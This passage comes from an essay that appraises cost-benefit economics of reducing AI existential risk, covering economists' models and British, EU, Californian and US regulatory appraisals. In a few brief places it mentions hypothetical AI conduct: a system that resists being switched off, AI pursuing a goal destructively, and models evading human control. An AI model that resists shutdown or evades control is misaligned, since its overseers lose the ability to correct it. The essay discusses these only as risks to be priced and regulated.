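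u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

The left side is the wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar could buy instead, multiplied by the value of surviving. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, so $10 million divided by American consumption of $56,000 per person gives about 180. Jones takes a 1% risk over two decades and supposes that 1% more spending lowers it by at least 0.01%:

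0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 180 comes from official practice and the 1% is a cautious reading of expert opinion, but the 0.01 is a guess. If it were 0.001, the answer would be 0.18% of GDP.

### From 1.8% to 15.8%

To solve the model fully, Jones needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ0 + φ · δ0 · e^(−αx)

Here δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger lasts ten years, and people give no weight to later generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

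| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

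Less effective spending lowers the best amount because the money achieves little. More effective spending lowers it too, because people need less of it.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was nearly always zero. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates the value of that first dollar as

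0.5 × 10 years × 0.6 = 3

where 0.5 is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, and 0.6 is the value of removing all of it, in years of GDP. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing.

The published chapter version of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing this risk is justified in most scenarios.

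However, the baseline figure in the March 2025 version fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. It lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per statistical life. The most likely explanation is a unit mismatch, which is visible in the approximation above. Eliminating the risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, and spending a year's GDP removes half of it, for a benefit of only 0.3 years of GDP. Multiplying by ten years compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. Without that factor, the best spending in the baseline case is zero, and the rule of thumb gives 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years instead of 1.8%.

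This result depends on an invented figure for what a year's GDP would achieve, so it doesn't show that money spent on AI safety is wasted. The formula also implies that the first tenth of a year's GDP, about $2.8 trillion in the United States, would remove only 7% of the removable risk. The cheapest precautions may well do far more per dollar than that.

The economist Danial Lashkari identified the same weak point when he discussed Jones's paper. He compared the rule of thumb, about $1,000 per person, with the baseline result of nearly $14,000. Most of the difference comes from effectiveness, since 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.275% in the baseline solution instead of 0.01%. Lashkari also pointed out that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is unclear what counts as an investment in AI safety. Most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast companies develop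 it, so an analyst can't easily separate the cost of safety from the cost of slower progress. In a comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten), one reader worried that a sudden $100 billion a year could backfire, since people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had earlier asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for growth. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year that people use it. They should continue until

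value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption in this calculation is about $40,000. The left side rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. With a curvature of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, while with a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

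| Curvature | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, which is below 6, so people should not use the AI at all for any of these curvatures.

With a curvature of 2, wellbeing in this model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Wellbeing is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become, so no amount of growth justifies a one-off extinction risk above 1 in 7. Longer lives can justify more risk, because both they and extinction change how long people live. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years without making them richer, someone who cared only about expected years of life would accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones therefore treats medical progress as the main exception to his cautious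 results.

Rich and poor people would also choose differently. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes twice the American average should refuse the AI, while someone who consumes half the average should accept a total risk of about 11%. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

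The evidence on curvature is mixed. Lashkari notes that the value of a statistical life seems to rise by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%, which implies a curvature of only 0.3 to 0.8. The value of a year of life would then fall relative to consumption as people got richer, so if using the AI were worthwhile at the start, people should never stop. But studies of saving and work often find a curvature above 1. Choices about ordinary sums of money may also be a poor guide to how people would, or should, gamble with everyone's survival.

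### A planner who rejects a 0.3% risk

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and powerful AI that raises growth to as much as 40% but may kill everyone at once. In their central case, AI raises growth to 30% and the discount rate is 3%. The planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction with log utility, 0.28% with a utility curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

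The very low figures depend on a choice of units. The model sets wellbeing at zero when consumption equals 1, which Growiec and Prettner describe as a minimum for subsistence. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 on this scale, which amounts to assuming that a person could survive on about a dollar a year. With a curvature of 2, wellbeing today is then already 99.998% of its maximum, so growth can add almost nothing. The last column of the table repeats the calculation using a scale on which a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

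| Curvature | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk the planner accepts | Risk accepted if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Higher curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but the effect is much smaller. An appraiser should not cite the 0.28% figure as evidence that people would reject nearly any risk.

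The paper's estimate of willingness to pay to remove a 10% risk, 70% or more of yearly consumption, is less sensitive to this choice. The figure is 87.5% in the central case and 80% on the alternative scale, assuming log utility and a payment every year for ever. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption grows by 30% a year, so after about seven years people would be richer than today even after paying 87.5%. The figure is also the most that complete safety would be worth, not an estimate of how much a government should spend on measures that remove only part of the risk.

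A lower discount rate can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on when the risk comes. With log utility and a 3% rate, the planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone after 42 years, because later wellbeing counts for little. At 1%, extinction would have to be at least 85 years away. But the lower rate also raises the immediate risk the planner would accept, from 45% to 69%, because the centuries of wealth that follow success count for more.

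### Is it enough to count people alive today?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid most of these assumptions by appraising a list of specific measures. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine published estimates to put the risk of one at about 1.85% over the next decade, which gives each American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe.

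Their list includes vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would prevent about 181,500 expected American deaths. At $7 million each, the lowest value in official use for American transport policy at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and sees the benefit only after ten years, and they discount at 7%:

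$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme therefore passes a cost-benefit test without counting benefits to foreigners or future generations. With the figures Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The argument succeeds if the estimate of 0.1 percentage points is right, but the support for it is thin. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours. They judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Their programme would cost about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. In Jones's model, at baseline values, spending the same share of GDP would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. The two estimates differ by a factor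 of 20, and no data exist to choose between them.

The test also covers the whole list, so it gives an average return. Suppose the best $100 billion of measures achieved 0.07 of the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, and the other $300 billion achieved 0.03. The first part would be worth about $450 billion and the second about $190 billion, so a government should fund the first and reject the second, even though the list as a whole passes. AI safety makes up at most $10 billion of the total. On the same cautious assumptions, its benefits would cover that cost if it lowered the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000 over the decade. That is a small reduction, but the figures for the whole list can't show that AI safety research would achieve it.

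Counting future generations can make the estimated benefit of reducing extinction risk far larger. Lowering the risk by one in a billion prevents eight expected deaths among people now alive, which is worth about $80 million. If the analyst also counts a thousand future people for every living one, the same reduction is worth about $80 billion. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that followed this reasoning would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose voters' support.

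They make a related criticism of Jason Matheny's 2007 article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. They think advocates should not calculate a measure's cost per life by counting all future lives and then compare that cost with a threshold governments designed for ordinary health spending. A government that funded everything that passed this test would spend far more than most citizens would accept.

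This is a good reason to report the benefits to future generations separately. It doesn't show that those benefits are worth nothing, and many people would pay something for them. Jones counts one future generation, as large as the present population, and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This modest allowance triples the value of survival. It matters most for programmes that would narrowly fail a cost-benefit test without it, and for decisions to accept catastrophic risk for the sake of growth, where the gains may go to people alive today while later generations bear most of the loss.

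### Does growth make people safer?

In the models so far, AI brings either growth or extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* that growth can also lower the risk, because richer people value their lives more and spend more on protecting them. As Growiec and Prettner's paper describes it, their model sets the yearly risk at

m = constant × C^ε × x^β

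where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume instead of spending on safety, and ε and β say how strongly each affects the risk. Suppose ε is 1 and β is 2. If output triples while the share consumed falls from 90% to 60%, consumption doubles, but the yearly risk falls by 11%. Humanity may therefore be passing through a "time of perils", in which it can build dangerous technology but is still too poor to spend enough on safety.

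Faster growth might be safer in the long run because, as *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains, accelerating technology can bring safety sooner. A dangerous period of 100 years with a yearly risk of 0.2% carries a total risk of 18%. Passing through it in 50 years cuts the total to 9.5%. But if moving faster raised the yearly risk to 0.5%, the total over those 50 years would be 22%, higher than on the slower path.

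The argument also fails if each new invention carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, because faster growth would then expose people to the same risks in less time. Much of the danger from AI seems to be like this. Safety research needs time as well as money, and competing companies may not spend the extra wealth on safety. The model is useful mainly as a warning that slower growth does not necessarily reduce risk.

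### The cost of waiting

Delay also does more direct harm, because people die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 62 million people die each year. If a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths as would be expected from a 0.8% chance of extinction. If it could have prevented only a tenth of them, the equivalent chance would be 0.08%.

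Bostrom counts only people who are now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching the AI at once increases expected lifespan if the risk of extinction p satisfies

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

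The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year today. At a discount rate of 3%, the long life is worth less than twice the short one, and the limit falls to about 44%.

A government could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. The table shows the delay that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds best if safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year.

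| Risk if launched today | Best delay without discounting | Best delay at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore often favours developing the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

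His calculation is useful because it quantifies a harm that most discussions of delay leave out. But maximising the average number of years can favour policies that few people would accept. A policy that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin toss between death and twice as many years, and he makes a mild allowance for this in some versions of the model. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

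Leaving out future generations matters more in Bostrom's analysis than it did in Shulman and Thornley's. Counting them would have strengthened Shulman and Thornley's case for the policy they recommended, but it would weaken Bostrom's, because a ten-year delay would do later generations little harm, while extinction would mean that they never existed. Bostrom leaves this comparison for later work, so his figures describe only what suits people alive today. Even they would disagree, since an 80-year-old has much more to lose from a ten-year delay than a 20-year-old does.

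### Two numbers nobody has measured

Before any catastrophe occurs, all these models put a finite price on a change in the chance of survival. Prices for extinction itself are much less reliable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) averages Posner's estimate of $600 trillion, equivalent to 12 billion lives at $50,000 each, with the world's total wealth of $487 trillion. Multiplying EPA's central value for a statistical life by 8 billion people gives about $86,000 trillion. People would not accept any of these sums in return for certain extinction, so the sums are useful only for weighting small changes in risk.

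For a small change, the price depends mostly on how large the risk is and how much of it the spending would remove. A programme that used 1% of one year's American GDP would cost about $850 per person. The table shows what such a programme would be worth to each person at $10 million per statistical life.

| Risk of extinction | Programme removes 0.1% of the risk | 1% of the risk | 10% of the risk |
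|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

The programme passes in five of the nine cases, and its value varies by a factor of 5,000. Using the lowest or highest official value for a life instead of $10 million would change these figures far less.

Economists have a large collection of opinions on the size of the risk, but these hardly narrow the range. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of estimates from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. The models rely on their creators' guesses for the share of the risk that spending can remove. An agency could avoid this guess by using break-even analysis. If the risk is 1%, this programme would have to remove 0.85% of that risk to be worth its cost. Engineers and security specialists could then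 discuss whether a particular set of safeguards is likely to achieve that, which is easier than agreeing on how much of GDP to spend on survival.

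## What official appraisals of AI rules have counted

Officials who appraise AI rules need to know the size of the risk and the share of it that a rule would remove, the same two numbers that economists guess in their models. So far, officials have mostly left both out. British and EU officials have estimated the cost of regulation in pounds and euros but used words to describe the harm it would prevent. American officials have recently moved toward the same practice, even for air pollution, where the evidence on harm is far better.

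### Britain's three options

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compared three ways of regulating AI with doing nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators would apply a set of principles without a legal duty to do so. Option 2 would add a central team to support the regulators and a duty for them to take the principles into account. Option 3 would create a new regulator with binding requirements modelled on the EU's AI Act. Its monetary estimates for these options are present values over ten years.

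| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | £203.4m | £387.0m | £7,566.7m |
| Greater demand for AI products | £35.9m | £35.9m | £56.7m |
| Reduced AI risks and harms | Low | Medium | High |
| Net value | −£167.6m | −£351.1m | −£7,510.1m |

The department calculated the last row by subtracting costs from benefits. The reduction in harm is rated "High" rather than valued in pounds, so it can't be added to the £56.7 million, and the calculation treats it as zero. The first page gives the result for option 2, −£351.1 million, as the policy's "Total Net Present Social Value". On these numbers, doing nothing is the best policy and the most protective option is the worst by a wide margin.

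The department still preferred option 2, although it comes out £183.5 million worse than option 1 in money. Option 2 offers clearer regulation and a "Medium" rather than a "Low" reduction in harm, so the choice implies that the department valued those two improvements at £183.5 million or more. Its rejection of option 3 implies that it valued a "High" reduction in harm, together with better-informed consumers and better products, at less than an extra £7.2 billion. These limits are rough because each option also has costs that the department did not price, such as lost innovation.

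At about £2 million per prevented death, roughly the value used in British transport appraisals, £7.2 billion equals the value of preventing 3,600 deaths over the decade. Cutting the probability that everyone in the country dies by about 1 in 19,000 would have the same value. Few people would expect that from rules on recruitment software. But a minister choosing between the options would want to know whether "High" means ten lives or ten thousand.

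The department considered extinction in its chapter on market failures. It said that people might program artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task requiring human-level intelligence) to do something devastating, or give it a good goal that it pursues destructively. It also mentioned a system that resists being switched off. The department called preparing for these dangers "prudent and sensible", but did not give them a separate line in its table of benefits.

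### A guess about trust, but none about harm

The one benefit with a price is extra profit for AI companies. The department reasoned that regulation would make people trust AI more, and that they would then buy more of it. For options 1 and 2 in 2023, the main part of the calculation was:

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

The 0.05 is the assumed rise in trust on a five-point scale. The 40% is used because two of the five kinds of risk that put buyers off concern regulation. The 0.12 measures how much more people buy when they perceive less risk, and comes from a study of online shopping. The last two numbers are the industry's revenue and profit margin. The department rated its confidence in both the 0.05 and the 0.12 as red, the lowest of three grades.

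Much of the cost estimate is no better supported. The department assumed that under option 1, half of AI companies and 5% of the 431,671 firms using AI would act to comply. Under option 3, it assumed that all AI companies and 40% of the firms using AI would do so. It also assumed that companies would face 10% of the EU's compliance costs per business under options 1 and 2. It wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside each of these assumptions, but still used them to calculate totals to the nearest £100,000. The department therefore included costs it had no evidence for, while leaving out most of the benefits for lack of evidence.

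The department did try to price one harm. A 2018 study had put the cost of workplace discrimination in Britain at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of it, and regulation made a discriminatory outcome 10% less likely, the benefit would be

£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million

which the department rounded to £100 million and left out of the totals. It could not say whether the figure was for one year or longer, because the study was no longer online. If it was yearly, ten years of it would be worth about £830 million at the British discount rate of the time, and option 2 would show a gain of £480 million instead of a loss of £351 million. If it was a single sum, the loss would still be about £250 million. The 1% and the 10% are invented, so this is weak evidence for the policy. It does suggest that the minus sign on the first page depended on which guesses the department was willing to include.

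Some of this guesswork began with Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the government commissioned. The consultants modelled how regulation would affect AI sales, investment and compliance costs. They concluded that bans would reduce the value of the AI market far more than any other measure, but that it was "not possible, at the moment" to quantify the benefits of preventing harm. They warned that readers would be tempted to look only at the numbers, which left out a key benefit of regulation. They also gave three reasons why the economic impact of regulation might be larger than they estimated, including lost productivity in other industries that use AI.

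In the department's defence, this was an early appraisal for a consultation, and the department promised better evidence later. A label such as "Medium" is also less misleading than a precise figure that nobody believes. But stating how much harm each option had to prevent to cover its cost would have been more useful, and would not have required an estimate of the harm itself.

### "Not quantifiable" in Brussels

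The European Commission had faced the same problem two years earlier, when it proposed the AI Act. It considered a voluntary label, separate laws for particular uses, binding rules for high-risk AI, and binding rules for all AI. It chose binding rules for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes for the rest. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

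The Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average AI system, which takes €170,000 to develop. This came to roughly 4% to 5% of investment in AI, or about €3 billion a year if the rules covered all AI uses. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of uses to count as high-risk, which reduced the total to a few hundred million euros. Outside checks would add about €100 million. At the top of the range, the whole scheme would cost around €1.30 for each person in the EU.

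The European Commission put no figure on the benefits of its AI rules. A draft table attached to its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) lists "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable". A note defines this as "impossible to calculate" and gives the example of the economic value of avoiding infringements of fundamental rights. The table lists greater trust in AI as "Not directly quantifiable", meaning that it could be calculated with much more data or many assumptions.

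The distinction is a good one, but the Commission misapplied it by grouping safety with rights. A breach of someone's right to a fair trial may have no sensible price, but governments routinely price injuries like those a faulty machine causes. The Commission lacked an estimate of how many injuries the Act would prevent, so safety belonged with trust, among the things that more data could settle.

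To compare the options, the Commission gave each one zero to three plus signs for how well it met each objective. In at least one passage, it came close to a rule that rights take priority over business losses. Its example was recruitment software that would be profitable only if its maker did not have to stop it discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that the right not to suffer discrimination would prevail over the lost business in such a case. It did not extend this reasoning to every AI system, and it rejected binding rules that would cover every system because of the cost.

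The Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's appraisals, rejected the first draft in December 2020. It wanted a fuller set of options, a clearer definition of high risk and a better account of what the rules would cost small firms. It approved the second draft, but still complained that the Commission had not justified its cost figures. It did not ask the Commission in either opinion to put a value on the harm avoided.

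Outsiders also argued about the costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the Brussels institute whose study the claim relied on, answered that a new quality management system could cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. A firm would pay the full amount only if it had no such system already. These sums are many times the Commission's figure per product, so even the costs, the part of the appraisal that had been quantified, were uncertain.

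The Commission's 2021 appraisal also does not cover the part of the law most closely related to catastrophic risk, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Lawmakers added these duties during later negotiations, after systems like ChatGPT had appeared.

### What California could price

California went further than Britain or the EU and put a large sum on a prevented harm. In 2024 its privacy regulator appraised a package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. It estimated that businesses would pay about $3.5 billion in the first year, and later cut this to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules. It also estimated that the rules would prevent $1.5 billion in cybercrime losses in the first year, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036.

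The regulator could price cybercrime because victims report their losses in dollars. It had no comparable record for people whom an algorithm unfairly refuses a job or a loan, so the benefits of the rules on automated decisions went largely unpriced. The cybercrime figure also depends on how much crime the audits would stop, which is a guess like the British 10%. That guess made regulation look good, while leaving harm out had the opposite effect.

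California's 2025 law on frontier AI is more directly about catastrophe, but it had no appraisal of this kind. It came from the legislature, whose committees estimate a bill's cost to the state budget but do not compare its benefits with its costs to society. This was a missed opportunity, because an analyst could use standard methods to value losses near the law's thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. At EPA's central value, 50 deaths come to $535 million.

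No official appraisal of a frontier-AI rule from 2025 or 2026 seems to include a probability or a value for a catastrophe.

### The American instructions

American agencies have had instructions for dealing with such gaps since 2003, when the White House budget office, OMB, issued Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) recounts that President Reagan ordered agencies in 1981 to show that the benefits of their most important rules would "outweigh" the costs, and that President Clinton later softened this to "justify".

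The 2003 version states that analysts cannot always put a monetary value on every important effect. When they can't, the option with the largest monetary net benefit is not necessarily the best one, and they have to use professional judgement. If the unvalued effects might change the result, they should carry out a break-even analysis. If scientists cannot agree on probabilities, analysts may present several scenarios without them. For rules with effects of $1 billion or more a year, they should also analyse the uncertainty formally. The circular has no separate method for human extinction, but an agency that followed these instructions would do more than enter "High" in a table.

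American security agencies already use break-even analysis for terrorism, where data is similarly lacking. A screening rule that costs $100 million a year, for instance, breaks even if it prevents one $10 billion attack in a hundred years.

In practice, agencies often ignore the instructions. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, cite a survey of 106 major rules issued between 2010 and 2013, in which agencies fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. Appraisals of rules on many subjects besides AI therefore also leave some costs or benefits unquantified.

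OMB replaced the circular in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version set a default discount rate of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft, recommended a global perspective where appropriate, and let agencies give more weight to gains for poorer people. It also discussed in more detail how to treat uncertainty and risk aversion.

Two of these changes would matter a great deal for catastrophic AI risk. Under the 2003 version, agencies should report results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. A benefit of $1 billion in fifty years is worth $228 million today at 3% and $34 million at 7%, compared with $372 million at 2%. The 2003 version also focuses on effects within the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. If a rule prevented 1,000 expected deaths spread evenly around the world, the analysis would count about 40 of them.

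Some economists who otherwise liked the revision criticized it. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers, supported an update with some caveats. Graham and Noe report that most of the reviewers opposed a single discount rate because it suggested more precision than the evidence allowed, and that every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis also opposed it.

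The new circular lasted little more than a year. On 20 January 2025 President Trump cancelled the Biden order that had led to the revision, and on 31 January he told OMB to revoke the 2023 text and reinstate the 2003 version. Graham and Noe write that by March 2026 agencies were again presenting results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. They expect a future administration to ask for several rates, though perhaps not those two.

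In February 2024 OMB issued guidance on ecosystem services, which told agencies to identify the services a rule would affect, measure the changes, price them where possible and describe the rest. The guidance was a companion to the 2023 circular, so it lost its basis when the older text returned. Graham and Noe still count ecosystem services among the Biden-era subjects worth discussing for the future. The episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes to add catastrophic risk to official guidance, because the ecosystem guidance was gone from practice within about a year even though economists had studied the subject for decades.

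### When an agency stops counting

In January 2026 EPA issued new emission limits for gas turbines without putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it had estimated such values for decades. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes the rule as routine, following a review required every eight years. EPA estimated what the limits would cost industry. For the two pollutants, it only listed some of the health effects, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*. In its economic analysis, quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision".

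EPA said that it would still consider the health effects without assigning them a monetary value. This position has some merit, because a single figure for lives saved can hide a wide range of estimates, and the Clean Air Act does not make every standard depend on a cost-benefit test. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards.

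But analysts can already avoid false precision by reporting a range. Suppose a limit costs $50 million and its health benefits are somewhere between $100 million and $400 million. The range is wide, but the benefits exceed the cost even at the low end. If the agency deletes the benefits, the analysis shows only the $50 million cost.

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* similarly argues that counting only companies' costs gives an unbalanced assessment and will lead to worse decisions about public health. The Regulatory Review's *The Opposite of Smart Regulation* (2026) defends putting money values on benefits because this places them "on a par with the costs", and denies that doing so means the government cares only about money. The law professor Dan Farber, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs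 Eases Deregulation*, thinks that removing the benefits in response to uncertainty may be "arbitrary and capricious", which is a ground on which courts can overturn a rule.

Farber also pointed out, in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Trump versus Cost-Benefit Analysis*, that scientists understand the harm from these two pollutants better than any other environmental damage. If the evidence on fine particles is too uncertain to support a dollar value, hardly any other evidence could support one, and an estimate of how much a licensing rule would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe certainly could not.

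The administration has been more relaxed about unquantified benefits when they come from deregulation. Shapiro's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes a White House memo that lists such benefits agencies need not quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". An unpriced benefit can therefore count for a lot if officials already want the policy. Shapiro notes that presidents of both parties have ignored analyses that went against their priorities.

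Judges may be less willing to accept a benefit without a number. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. Graham and Noe list later cases in which courts struck down rules because the agency had not shown that the benefits were in reasonable proportion to the costs, including a 2026 case on the information companies must file before a merger. They argue that courts will demand more cost-benefit analysis now that judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Both once worked in the White House office that reviews such analyses, and they acknowledge that this may bias them. Even so, an agency would take a considerable legal risk if it defended an expensive AI rule by describing the benefit only as "High".

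### Nobody appraises doing nothing

A proposed rule prompted each of these appraisals. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, sees this as a basic flaw in how the United States deals with catastrophic risk. An agency has to analyse costs and benefits and send its work to the White House only when it wants to regulate, so nobody checks whether leaving a danger alone was sensible.

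A rule normally needs a full analysis once its effect on the economy reaches $100 million a year, but a decision to accept a much larger risk needs none. For example, if AI had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing everyone, the expected toll in the United States would be about 3,400 deaths a year, or $36 billion at EPA's central value of a statistical life.

Livermore proposed adding a second kind of review, in which agencies would have to look for catastrophic risks in their own fields and the White House would examine their findings and whether they should act. This would help most with dangers that no single agency covers, such as those from AI. It would also create a lot of work for a small office. Graham and Noe estimate that the office has 40 to 60 staff, though they also argue that improving a single large rule by 10% can be worth ten times the office's yearly budget.

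Officials do sometimes consider the failure to regulate. When John Graham ran the White House office, he began sending agencies "prompt letters" suggesting new rules. One of the first, in 2001, urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats, which the agency did two years later. But the letters were rare and optional. In 2022 Congress also ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The resulting report, published in 2024 by the research institute RAND, covered AI along with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. It described the danger but did not appraise any particular rule against it.

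In 2023, when OMB was revising Circular A-4, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation then called the Legal Priorities Project, asked it to add guidance on catastrophic and existential risks. The institute wanted agencies to consider these risks even when the probabilities were very small or hard to estimate. This reform is smaller than Livermore's and easier to adopt, but it would affect only agencies that were already writing a rule, and it could be cancelled as easily as the rest of the circular was. Congress could make either reform more durable by putting it into law.

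Both proposals would keep cost-benefit analysis and widen what it covers. Andrew Leigh, a serving Australian minister, took the same position in his May 2026 lecture and did not argue that extinction is too terrible or too uncertain to analyse. His comparison of AI with a fast but risky bridge supports keeping the method. A government has to weigh the danger against the time saved, because it would never build anything if it looked only at the danger and would build the bridge too soon if it looked only at the time saved.

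Leigh's lecture does not remove the difficulty of estimating how much a rule would raise the chance of survival, but officials already have a way to report a number they distrust. The British department could have given a range for the harm prevented and rated it red, as it did with its guesses about what companies would pay.

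## One AI rule appraised in four ways

An invented rule shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a US agency requires developers to test their most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus or evading human control, and to hold back any model that fails. The tests cost $10 billion over ten years. The rule's cost and effects are also invented, but the population of 340 million and the $10 million value of a statistical life are close to the real US figures.

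### Full pricing

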